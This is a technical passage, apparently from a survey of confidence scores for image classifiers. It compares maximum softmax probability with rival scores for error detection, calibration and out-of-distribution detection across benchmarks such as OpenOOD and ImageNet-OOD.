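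### A comparison across six datasets

Jaeger and colleagues brought together methods that separate research fields had rarely compared with one another. Their six datasets were wildlife-camera photographs (iWildCam), microscope images of tissue (CAMELYON), ImageNet photographs grouped into broad classes (BREEDS), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers of SVHN. They tested classifiers on images from the training source and on several kinds of changed image:

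- Corrupted images had one of 15 defects, such as noise or blur, at one of five strengths.
- Sub-class shifts kept the classes but changed their members. A classifier that has to tell apes from bears might receive a species of ape that was missing from its training set.
- New-class shifts added objects that belonged to none of the classes, either related ones (a meerkat for the ape-and-bear classifier) or unrelated ones (a house number).

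The competing measures included the entropy of the class probabilities, the largest logit and a distance between features. Three others required special training. Corbière and colleagues' ConfidNet trains an extra network to predict the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. Deep Gamblers adds an output for declining to choose a class, and a method by DeVries and Taylor trains a network to output its own confidence. The comparison also included Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 50 times on the same image, with random units switched off each time, and averages the probabilities. The largest averaged probability is still an MCP, but computing it takes 50 passes instead of one.

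The table gives some of the AURCs for convolutional networks, multiplied by 1,000, so 62.3 means an error rate of 6.2 percent, averaged over all levels of coverage.

| Test images | MCP | MCP with dropout | ConfidNet | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, same source | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 90.2 |
| Tissue, same source | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 10.1 |
| Tissue, sub-class shift | 143 | 151 | 132 | 143 |
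| CIFAR-100, same source | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 269 | 290 | 312 |
| CIFAR-10, same source | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 6.38 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-100 with unrelated photographs | 321 | 318 | 285 | 270 |

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures. With both convolutional networks and vision transformers, either plain MCP or its dropout version was best or close to best on nearly all tests that included no new classes.

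The conclusion is about consistency, and other methods did better on some individual tests. ConfidNet had a lower AURC than either softmax baseline on both tissue tests, although results on that dataset varied so much that the researchers ran the experiment ten times instead of the usual five. On wildlife photographs, ConfidNet's AURC was more than twice that of the MCP. The plain MCP was rarely the best of the softmax scores for convolutional networks. On test images from the training source, the dropout version beat it on all six datasets. Part of this gain came from higher accuracy, because averaging over 50 passes corrected some answers.

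Dropout can also make MCP worse at catching mistakes. For a vision transformer on shifted tissue images, the AURC (lower is better) was 62.5 for plain MCP and 304 for the dropout version.

On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network was right 94.35 percent of the time, so a useless confidence score would leave an average error rate of 5.65 percent. The MCP reduced it to 0.56 percent. A perfect ranking would have reached about 0.16 percent, so the MCP achieved more than nine tenths of the possible reduction.

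Some other scores did better than the MCP on unrelated new classes, but not with every set of images. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and unrelated photographs as the new images, the largest logit reduced the AURC from the MCP's 321 to 270. With house numbers as the new images, the largest logit had an AURC of 544 and the MCP 533. The researchers used the feature distance only with the transformer. It had a lower AURC than the MCP when they mixed unrelated photographs into CIFAR-10 (185 against 208), but a higher one on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (16.0 against 9.77). In the new-class tests, they counted every new object as a failure and left out the classifier's mistakes on familiar images, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary errors.

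### Medical images

Bernhardt and colleagues asked whether the same holds in medicine, where a hospital might send low-confidence images to a doctor. They compared nine scores on six datasets: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. The scores included ensembles of separately trained networks, Monte Carlo dropout, ConfidNet and TrustScore, which compares an image's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. They used the same architecture and training penalties for every score so that they would not mistake a gain in accuracy for a better confidence measure.

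None of the nine scores beat the softmax baseline consistently. Repeating most of the comparison with two other architectures gave the same result. TrustScore did well on several datasets but much worse on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the network's features separated the classes less clearly.

The baseline differed slightly from the MCP on two of the datasets, chest X-rays and retinas. The researchers set the cut-off for a positive diagnosis to produce 20 percent false positives on validation images, so a network could diagnose pneumonia at a probability below one half. They used the probability of the network's diagnosis as its confidence, even when the other diagnosis was more probable. On the other four datasets, the baseline was the MCP.

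Maximum class probability can miss many of a classifier's mistakes, even though it is hard to beat as a confidence score. Its AUROC exceeded 75 percent on every dataset, well above chance. But when Bernhardt and colleagues set the threshold to keep 80 percent of the correct answers, a large share of the wrong ones also passed on most datasets. At that threshold, a doctor would re-examine one in five correct cases and still not see many of the incorrect ones.

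### Scores that repeat the MCP's information

Many rivals fail to improve on the MCP, partly because some rely on nearly the same information. *ShiftGuard* (2026) found that MCP and entropy ranked test images in almost the same order for a classifier with ten classes of animals and vehicles. The correlation between the two rankings rounded to 1.000. Adding a measure of distance between features made error detection worse.

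Scores computed from the same probabilities can rank images differently. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives the example of two images with class probabilities of (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.55, 0.23, 0.22). The MCP is higher for the first image, but the gap between the two highest probabilities is larger for the second, at 0.32 against 0.21. The paper compared the MCP, the entropy and this gap on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with two kinds of network, and each score performed best in at least one comparison. Identifying the best score with certainty required labels for 68 to 91 percent of the 10,000 test images, so a small labelled sample may not be enough to choose between them.

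Another approach checks whether the classifier's answer stays the same when the image changes slightly. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six mild changes, such as a two-degree rotation or slight blurring. Their consistency score combines how often the label stayed the same with how little the confidence moved. Its AUROC averaged 81.9 percent over 16 combinations of network and dataset, compared with 87.6 percent for the MCP. It scored below the MCP in all 16 and needed 8 to 15 times as much computation.

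Their explanation starts from the margin γ, the lead of the top logit over the second. Let Δ be the vector of changes that a rotation or blur makes to the logits. The label can change only if the top logit and some rival together move far enough to close the gap between them, which requires

γ ≤ |Δ_top| + |Δ_rival| ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖.

Whether the label changes therefore depends on the margin, which the original output already contains, and on how far the logits move. The movement adds information only if the logits move more for wrong answers than for right answers with the same original logits. Kalita and Singh compared answers with similar margins and found that the size of the movement detected errors with an AUROC of 51.5 percent, barely better than guessing.

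This account also predicts that consistency should help on images that distort the original output. The consistency signals beat the margin on CIFAR-10 images corrupted with noise, but this gain did not carry over to other kinds of change. In telling ordinary images from images altered to cause mistakes, the consistency signals had an AUROC of 83 percent, compared with 37 percent for the MCP, which tended to be higher on the altered images.

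The pattern extends to video. In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise human actions from video frames and patterns of motion. On the large Kinetics-600 dataset, the MCP had an AUROC of 87.3 percent for error detection, against 81.3 percent for the largest logit. On EPIC-Kitchens, the largest logit was slightly ahead, at 76.9 against 76.5 percent. They then changed how the networks were trained, while still using the MCP as the confidence score. Their method penalises a network when its combined confidence falls below its confidence from the frames or the motion alone, a drop that was more common among wrong answers. It also trains on artificial failures, made by swapping features between the frames and the motion. This raised the AUROC by up to 1.63 percent over the best earlier methods.

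### Scores that beat it

*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) tested 84 ImageNet classifiers and found that alternative scores computed after training gave considerable gains over the MCP on 58 of them. The most useful alternative was a normalised version of the largest logit. On the other 26 classifiers, the MCP was already the best score. Once each classifier used its best score, accuracy accounted for almost all the remaining differences in AURC. The MCP can therefore rank predictions poorly because of how a network scales its logits, even when the logits contain enough information for a better ranking.

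Averaging several predictions can also improve the ranking. Kalita and Singh averaged the probabilities for an image and its flipped or slightly shifted copies, which raised the AUROC of MCP from 92.0 percent for a single pass to 93.9 percent on 14 CIFAR-10 networks but made no difference on a separate group of 13 networks. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) found that an ensemble of five networks had the largest gains of the methods they compared on CIFAR-100. Bernhardt and colleagues found no consistent gain from ensembles of three on medical images, so the benefit probably depends on the task and on how different the networks are.

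Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, beat the MCP more reliably by adding to it. Their method, CANARY, takes the features from the network's last hidden layer and removes the 512 directions in which they vary most over the training images. Variation in those directions mainly separates the classes, so the MCP already reflects it. In the remaining directions, CANARY measures the distance from the new image to its 100th-nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class. An image far from its supposed class is suspect even when its MCP is high. CANARY converts the MCP and the closeness to the class into percentiles, s_m and s_r, and ranks images by

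S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r,

where a set of ordinary labelled images determines the weight w.

Shin and Kim tested CANARY with five ImageNet classifiers, each on 77 altered versions of the test data, including corrupted photographs, drawings and unusually difficult natural images. By excess AURC, CANARY equalled or beat the MCP in 382 of the 385 tests, and its largest loss was negligible. The gains were small, with average AUROC rising from 85.37 to 85.45 percent for a vision transformer and from 83.18 to 84.06 percent for EfficientNet-B4, where the MCP had been weaker. The best weights gave the MCP 70 to 95 percent of the influence.

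CANARY cannot catch a mistake whose features are typical of the wrong class. It also needs access to the network's features and, for ImageNet, about 0.6 gigabytes of stored training data. An engineer with that access has good reason to use CANARY on a classifier with a weak MCP, but less reason if the MCP already ranks predictions well.

### Probabilities that round to exactly 1

Some unfavourable results for the MCP came from rounding in computer arithmetic. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a probability extremely close to 1 is rounded to exactly 1. If the top logit leads nine equal logits by 20 in one answer and by 30 in another, the error probabilities are about 2 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic gives both answers an MCP of 1, so the MCP can't rank one above the other.

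For such a ten-class network, the MCP becomes exactly 1 at a lead of about 9.8 in 16-bit arithmetic, 18.8 in 32-bit and 38.9 in 64-bit. Jaeger and colleagues noticed the fault when the MCP's results worsened after they stored logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space. They found that 32-bit numbers, the usual default, also caused substantial losses. The table shows the effect on a vision transformer that classified 98.8 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

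| Precision | Share of top probabilities affected (%) | AUROC (%) | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92.2 | 69.3 | 7.61 |
| 32-bit | 81.8 | 85.9 | 3.48 |
| 64-bit | 1.9 | 94.9 | 0.95 |

The network and its answers were the same in all three rows. When a right and a wrong answer both have an MCP of 1, the pair counts as half a success in the AUROC, even if the logits would have put the right answer first. This lowers the AUROC most for accurate, confident networks, because they produce the largest leads. The convolutional network, an older type, had an AUROC of 93.7 percent on CIFAR-10 in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. The transformer therefore appeared to rank its answers much worse than the convolutional network at 32 bits, but ranked them slightly better at 64 bits.

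Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before the softmax, or dividing them by a temperature above 1. Neither change requires retraining. A paper that compares a new score with a vision transformer's MCP computed in 32-bit arithmetic may overstate the new score's improvement, because rounding has erased part of the MCP's ranking.

### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

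Researchers introduced temperature scaling to correct the values of the probabilities rather than their order. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that modern networks were more accurate but less well calibrated than those of a decade earlier. It compared a five-layer LeNet with a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, and traced the change to larger networks and newer methods of normalisation and regularisation. The newer networks were typically overconfident, meaning that their average MCP exceeded their accuracy.

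Temperature scaling corrects a trained network's calibration by using the temperature T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled images kept out of training. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the expected calibration error of one 110-layer network from 12.7 to 1.0 percent.

Image classifiers are no longer generally overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer networks such as ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were underconfident on ImageNet test images. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2 percent but a calibration error of 9.4 percent, while an older vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8 percent and a calibration error of 3.8 percent. Temperature scaling reduced these errors to 1.6 and 2.1 percent, respectively.

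Temperature scaling fitted to clean images can worsen calibration on corrupted ones. Corruption lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence, so an underconfident network may become better calibrated on corrupted images. Temperature scaling removes the underconfidence that would have offset the loss of accuracy. For EVA, it increased the calibration error by 3.4 percentage points on the most severely corrupted images.

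Temperature scaling can also change the order in which the MCP ranks images. Bernhardt and colleagues wrote that it leaves error detection unaffected, and Kalita and Singh likewise that it preserves the MCP's ranking. That is true for two classes but not for three or more. Consider two images in a three-class network:

| Logits | MCP at T = 1 | MCP at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.787 | 0.965 |
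| (1.5, 0, −10) | 0.818 | 0.953 |

At T = 1 the second image ranks higher, and at T = 0.5 the first does. In terms of the top logit's leads d_j over the other classes,

MCP = 1 / [1 + Σ_j exp(−d_j / T)].

The first image has two competing classes, each with a logit 2 below the top class's. The second has only one serious competitor, but its logit is just 1.5 below. Lowering T makes the sum depend more on the closest competitor, which favours the first image, while raising T gives more weight to the more distant classes, which favours the second. The order changes at a temperature of about 0.72. With only two classes, each image has a single logit gap, so no temperature can change the order. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which three images change order both when the temperature falls to 0.3 and when it rises to 3.

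In practice the reordering usually helps a little. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) examined 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that temperature scaling usually improved the AUROC. Rabanser and Papernot found that on CIFAR-100 it left the distance from a perfect ranking largely unchanged, though it clearly improved calibration. Where a study computes the MCP in 32-bit arithmetic, some of the gain from a temperature above 1 may come from separating probabilities that had rounded to 1.

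### From a good ranking to a known error rate

The benchmarks measure how well MCP ranks correct answers above wrong ones, so a high AUROC does not mean that the probabilities themselves are accurate. The classifier in *ShiftGuard*, for example, had an AUROC of about 92 percent for error detection. On a separate set of 1,000 images, its average MCP was 98.1 percent but its accuracy was 92.4 percent, so it made about four times as many mistakes as its probabilities implied.

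Choosing the threshold from labelled images works without calibrated probabilities, but the resulting error rate may not hold on other data. In tests by Jaeger and colleagues on tissue images, the average error rate among kept answers rose from 1.0 to 14.3 percent when the images came from a shifted source. Rabanser and Papernot found that stronger shifts moved the results further from those of a perfect ranking.

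The choice and size of the datasets matter too. Bernhardt and colleagues tested the network on 156 breast ultrasound images, a fifth of their 780. At 74 percent accuracy, it made only about 40 mistakes, too few to estimate precisely how many a threshold would catch. They advise checking such a system on data representative of the setting where it will be used.

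## How well it recognises unfamiliar inputs, compared with other scores

Researchers designed most of the other scores for OOD detection, and many of them outperform MCP on that task. Their advantage is largest when the unfamiliar images look nothing like the training data. It shrinks to a point or two of AUROC, and sometimes disappears, when the images show new kinds of object photographed in the same way as the training images.

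### The main rivals

The simplest rival is the maximum logit, max_k z_k, which is the top logit before the softmax. The energy score uses all the logits:

E(x) = −ln[exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)].

A lower energy indicates a more familiar input, so comparisons with the MCP use −E, which is higher for familiar inputs. Both scores need only the logits and take no more work to compute than the MCP.

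ODIN, as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes it, combines temperature scaling with a small change to the input. It computes the MCP at a high temperature T, moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises this MCP, and computes the MCP again on the changed image x′:

x′ = x + ε · sign[∇ ln MCP_T(x)], and the score is MCP_T(x′).

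The method relies on the change to raise the score more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. It needs a gradient for every pixel and a second pass through the network. The user also has to choose T and ε, usually with the help of some unfamiliar images.

The Mahalanobis score does not use the logits. It takes the feature vector e(x) from the last hidden layer and finds its distance to the nearest class average μ_c:

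s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training features. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the training images vary little. The score requires access to the features and a pass over the training data to compute the averages and Σ.

Outlier exposure changes the network instead of the score. It retrains the classifier with real images from outside its classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give its loss as

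average of −ln p(y|x) over training images + α × average of −(1/K) Σ_k ln p(k|x′) over outlier images.

The second term favours evenly spread probabilities, as Hein and colleagues' training on noise does, but it requires someone to choose a collection of outlier photographs.

### What the MCP leaves out

The logarithm of the MCP is the sum of the maximum logit and the energy:

ln MCP(x) = max_k z_k − ln[Σ_k exp(z_k)] = max_k z_k + E(x).

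The MCP thus depends only on the gap between the maximum logit and −E, and the overall level of the logits cancels out. Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, recount an equivalent result, that ln MCP is itself an energy, computed after subtracting the top logit from all the logits. A few three-class examples show the effect:

| Logits | MCP | Maximum logit | −E |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.936 | 4 | 4.07 |
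| (7, 4, 3) | 0.936 | 7 | 7.07 |
| (4, 4, 0) | 0.495 | 4 | 4.70 |

Adding 3 to each of the logits (4, 1, 0) gives (7, 4, 3), which has the same MCP but raises the other two scores by 3. If unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker signals in the later layers, as Kang and colleagues found, the overall level of the logits contains information that the MCP lacks. However, training does not set this level directly, because the cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits.

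An input with logits of (4, 4, 0) fits two classes equally well. Its MCP is low, but its maximum logit is the same as for (4, 1, 0) and its −E is higher. An ambiguous digit can therefore look familiar by its maximum logit or energy, which is correct for OOD detection but unhelpful for finding likely mistakes.

The table also suggests why the maximum logit and the energy usually perform alike. By the identity, −E exceeds the maximum logit by −ln MCP, which is at most ln K. This difference is at most about 2.3 in a ten-class network, and is close to zero when MCP is close to 1.

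### Large inputs mislead these scores too

The maximum logit and the negative energy, −E, can both fail on inputs far from a ReLU network's training data. In the last linear region that a ray enters, the logit of class k is αs_k + a_k, where α is the scaling factor and s_k is the slope. For large α, the class m with the largest slope has the maximum logit, αs_m + a_m, and −E exceeds it by at most ln K, where K is the number of classes. If s_m is positive, both scores grow without limit as α increases, so the input appears more familiar as it moves farther from the training data.

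The toy network with two classes from the discussion of the ReLU theorem shows that they can even do worse than the MCP at moderate distances:

| Distance t | Logits of A and B | MCP | Maximum logit | −E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 0 | 0.88 | 2 | 2.13 |
| 6 | 6, 6 | 0.50 | 6 | 6.69 |
| 20 | 20, 27 | 0.999 | 27 | 27.00 |

If the training data end at t = 2, the MCP falls to its minimum at t = 6, where the classes tie. The maximum logit and the negative energy, −E, triple between those points, so both scores wrongly rate the input at t = 6 as more familiar.

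The maximum logit and −E do better on rays along which every logit falls, because both tend to minus infinity while the MCP still tends to 1. The Mahalanobis score is safer. In the last region, the features have the form αu + b, so the squared distance to every class average grows with α² unless u is zero. However, this limit doesn't show how well the score handles nearby inputs, and on ordinary photographs the Mahalanobis score is often the weakest of the group.

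### Standings on OpenOOD

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested about 40 methods under one set of rules, which later studies still use. It divided the unfamiliar images into near and far groups. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near group contains other small photographs of objects, and the far group contains digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet's thousand classes were too varied to sort the unfamiliar images by meaning, so it sorted them by how hard they were for existing detectors to identify. Part of the gap between near and far results on ImageNet therefore comes from how the groups were chosen.

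The table gives AUROCs in percent. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of the full collection. The nearest-neighbour score uses the distance from an image's features to similar training features. ASH removes many of the last hidden layer's activations and adjusts the rest.

| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
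| MCP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 83.3 | 90.1 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 82.9 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 82.5 | 90.9 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 81.6 | 93.2 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 82.4 | 93.9 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | 84.8 | 89.0 | – | – |

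On near images, the MCP was slightly ahead of the energy score on every collection except CIFAR-100, where the energy score had an AUROC of 80.9 percent against the MCP's 80.3. On far images, the MCP was behind the energy score on every collection, and its AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell to 77.8 percent. The largest gap was between the MCP and ASH on ImageNet's far images, where the MCP ranked an unfamiliar image above a familiar one in 14.8 percent of pairs, compared with 4.3 percent for ASH. On ImageNet's near images, ASH was ahead by about 2 points.

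No method performed best on every dataset. ASH was the best of these on ImageNet but the worst on CIFAR-10, where it scored about 12 points below the MCP on both groups. It also became much less accurate at detecting unfamiliar inputs when Zhang and colleagues switched from convolutional networks to vision transformers. The Mahalanobis score was reasonable on CIFAR-10 but close to guessing on ImageNet's near images.

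Outlier exposure gave the best results on CIFAR-10, partly because the outlier photographs used in training closely resembled one of the near test sets, though they came from 597 classes absent from the tests. On CIFAR-100, it raised the near AUROC to 88.3 percent, 8 points above the MCP's, but its far AUROC of 81.4 percent was below the nearest-neighbour score's 82.4. On ImageNet-200's far images, it did worse than ordinary training with the MCP. These results agree with the experiments on training with noise, in which networks learned most about images like those they had trained on.

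On batches of 200 ImageNet photographs, computing the MCP or the maximum logit added almost nothing to the network's normal running time, while some other methods, including ASH and the nearest-neighbour score, took far longer. The nearest-neighbour score also requires storing features from the training images, which can expose private data.

Training the network with a different loss doesn't reliably help either. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compared cross-entropy with three other losses, with five training runs each, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. Cross-entropy, scored by the MCP or the entropy, gave the most consistent AUROCs. Each loss was paired with a score suited to it, so the study compares combinations of loss and score.

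### New objects or new kinds of picture

A detector can do well on these benchmarks by using differences in camera, framing or resolution, because the unfamiliar photographs came from another source. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built a test that largely removes these differences. Its 31,807 images, in 637 new classes, come from the same larger collection as ImageNet's thousand classes. They spent 20 hours choosing classes that a person could distinguish from the known ones. For example, they rejected violas because ImageNet already has violins.

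They then compared nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. OpenImage-O, the other test in the table, contains new classes from a different source.

| Score | AUROC on OpenImage-O (%) | AUROC on ImageNet-OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 |

ASH beat the MCP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trailed it by 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD. The best of the nine scores on ImageNet-OOD, which uses the cosine between features and class weights, beat the MCP by only 0.9 points. Much of the other scores' advantage in the older tests therefore seems to come from picking up differences in the style or source of the pictures, not from recognising new objects.

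A ResNet-50 correctly classified a photograph of an ostrich, and every score the researchers examined ranked it above 99 percent of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD. When they zoomed in on the bird, the network still classified it correctly with an MCP of 98 percent, which ranked it above 95.3 percent of those images. Its energy score ranked it above only 83.7 percent of them, and its ViM score above 61.6 percent.

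Sensitivity to style is useful if a system should reject blurred or unusual pictures, but unhelpful if it should classify them. The MCP is also sensitive to style. When Yang and colleagues counted drawings, sculptures and other renditions of known classes as familiar, the MCP ranked them no better than photographs of new classes, with an AUROC of 48.0 percent. The energy score did worse, at 38.9 percent. In the OpenOOD tests, counting corrupted and restyled images as familiar lowered the MCP's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 76.0 to 60.8 percent.

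Yang and colleagues also ran the scores on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. These networks had learned nothing, so no image should have been more familiar to them than any other. The detectors performed at about chance on photographs of new classes, but they tended to rate blurred photographs as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. A detector can therefore favour some kinds of noise even when the network is untrained.

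### Mistakes that look unfamiliar

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 scores on 56 ImageNet classifiers with the same ResNet-50 architecture but different training methods. The MCP was among the lower-ranked scores on average. SCALE, which rescales the network's features, had the best mean rank, 5.15, so other scores often beat it. The interaction between score and network explained 21 percent of the variation in AUROC, far more than the choice of score or network alone.

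They split the familiar images by whether the network had classified them correctly, which shows where the MCP loses:

| AUROC (%) | MCP | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified against unfamiliar images | 90.7 | 89.1 |
| Misclassified against unfamiliar images | 67.7 | 84.0 |
| Correctly classified against misclassified images | 84.8 | 63.2 |

The MCP was slightly better than the nearest-neighbour score at telling correctly classified images from unfamiliar ones. It was worse overall because it also gave low scores to familiar images that the network misclassified. For a network with 76 percent accuracy, these figures imply an overall AUROC of about 85 percent for the MCP and about 88 percent for the nearest-neighbour score.

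Averaged over all the scores, the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images rose with classification accuracy up to about 76 percent, the level of the standard training method, and then declined slightly. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to training techniques that blend images or soften labels, which narrow the range of the logits and make familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart.

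### Narrow fields

Most benchmarks use varied photographs for training. *Beyond the Class Subspace* reports that the standard scores, including MCP, energy and Mahalanobis, do worse when all the training images come from one field, such as medical scans or factory inspection.

In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) found that a score can even rank images in the wrong order. They applied nine scores to a fixed CLIP model, first on ordinary photographs and then on microscope images of familiar and unfamiliar types of bowel tissue.

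| Score | AUROC on four sets of photographs (%) | AUROC on three sets of tissue images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | 87.9 to 94.6 | 29.9 to 40.5 |
| Energy | 98.5 to 99.2 | 43.6 to 67.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 93.1 to 96.6 | 53.5 to 79.6 |

On one tissue set, the MCP was higher for a familiar image than for an unfamiliar one only 29.9 percent of the time. Each test had only 250 familiar and 250 unfamiliar images, so the figures are uncertain by a few points, but chance cannot explain a result this far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The Mahalanobis score did best on two of the three tissue sets, although it was close to guessing on OpenOOD's hardest ImageNet test.

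As a remedy, Wisell and Sekeh propose testing the scores on a small labelled sample from the place where they will be used. On the first tissue set, a simple average of all nine scores had an AUROC of 68.6 percent. Weighting each score by its performance on the sample, and dropping any that did no better than chance, raised it to 78.7 percent. Their full system, in which language models choose which scores to run, still worked with only 50 labelled images. Using language models to choose added little, since scores picked at random with the same weights did equally well. However, the sample must include unfamiliar images, which a user may not have before the system is in service.

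### The case that these scores answer the wrong question

A classifier's probabilities indicate which known class an input is likely to belong to. Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the score can make it a reliable test of whether the input came from a different source, because classifiers are not trained to distinguish their classes from everything else.

If the argument is right, the MCP should be low for a familiar input that fits several classes and high for an unfamiliar input that has the distinguishing features of one class. Li and colleagues looked for both failures.

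For ambiguous familiar inputs, Li and colleagues used ImageNet photographs to which human annotators had given several correct labels, such as a picture of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. The logit scores indicated markedly less confidence on these than on other ImageNet photographs, and separated them from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60 percent. These photographs were deliberately selected to be difficult, but they come from the same source as the training data and are common in ImageNet.

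In one experiment, a small network trained to tell cars from trucks classified many pictures of dogs as trucks. Its confidence had about the same distribution for these dogs as for real trucks, so no threshold on the MCP could separate them. The same thing happened with larger networks trained on all of ImageNet. Pictures of striped surfaces, a class in the Textures collection, received about as much confidence as familiar photographs, and every logit score performed close to chance on these pictures.

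Scores based on feature distances had a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 percent accuracy. Its features for dogs overlapped with those for cats, because the training task didn't require it to learn what distinguishes the two. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 53.7 percent, where chance is 50 percent.

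### Whether larger models or other remedies help

To find out how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector could not do this, because it would not have the unfamiliar images in advance. They treat the remaining error as a lower limit for any score based on those features. This limit is an estimate, because a more flexible classifier might separate the images better.

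Even for ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer pre-trained on internet images, this error was above 5 percent on ImageNet-OOD. The best practical score did much worse than the linear classifier at every model size. Much of the shortfall came from features irrelevant to distinguishing familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Keeping only the most useful directions improved the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average over four networks, but those directions differed between sets of unfamiliar images.

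The MCP recognised unfamiliar images better with larger models. At the threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar images, a ResNet-50 accepted 77.4 percent of the ImageNet-OOD images and 66.2 percent of the textures, while ViT-G/14 accepted 56.2 and 48.0 percent. The average acceptance rate over 14 models and three sets of unfamiliar images was 66.5 percent. Some models with especially good results had been pre-trained on the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn, so the images were not really new to them.

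The other remedies each had a cost or a gap:

- Outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of new classes but not on handwritten digits. It also lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on altered or differently sourced images of known classes by more than 10 percent. The loss is easy to miss, because in the OpenOOD tests accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell only from 95.1 to 94.6 percent.
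- An extra "none of these" class worked for unfamiliar objects similar to its training examples. A network learned keyboards and porcupines as its known classes, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.
- Bayesian methods, which represent uncertainty about the network's own weights, became less useful as the training set grew. With more data the weights become more certain, but unfamiliar inputs do not become any rarer.

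Modelling how common each input is does not necessarily give the best score for recognising unfamiliar ones, as Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example. Suppose familiar values have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar values have the same distribution shifted to a mean of 2. A perfect model of the familiar data scores each value by its closeness to 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5 percent. Scoring each value by how low it is gives 92.1 percent, even though this rule corresponds to a model that fits the familiar data very badly, with its mean at minus infinity. The rule does better because the best score depends on where the unfamiliar values lie, which cannot be learned from familiar data alone.

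### What can be said for the MCP anyway

The argument shows that the MCP is not guaranteed to detect OOD inputs, and the dogs and stripes show that it sometimes fails completely. The MCP can still be useful, because a score can correlate with unfamiliarity without measuring it. The filtering that Pearce and colleagues describe gives a reason to expect such a correlation. On ImageNet-OOD, where the new classes come from the same source as the old ones, the MCP has an AUROC of about 80 percent, well above chance. Li and colleagues themselves describe it as highly competitive with later methods.

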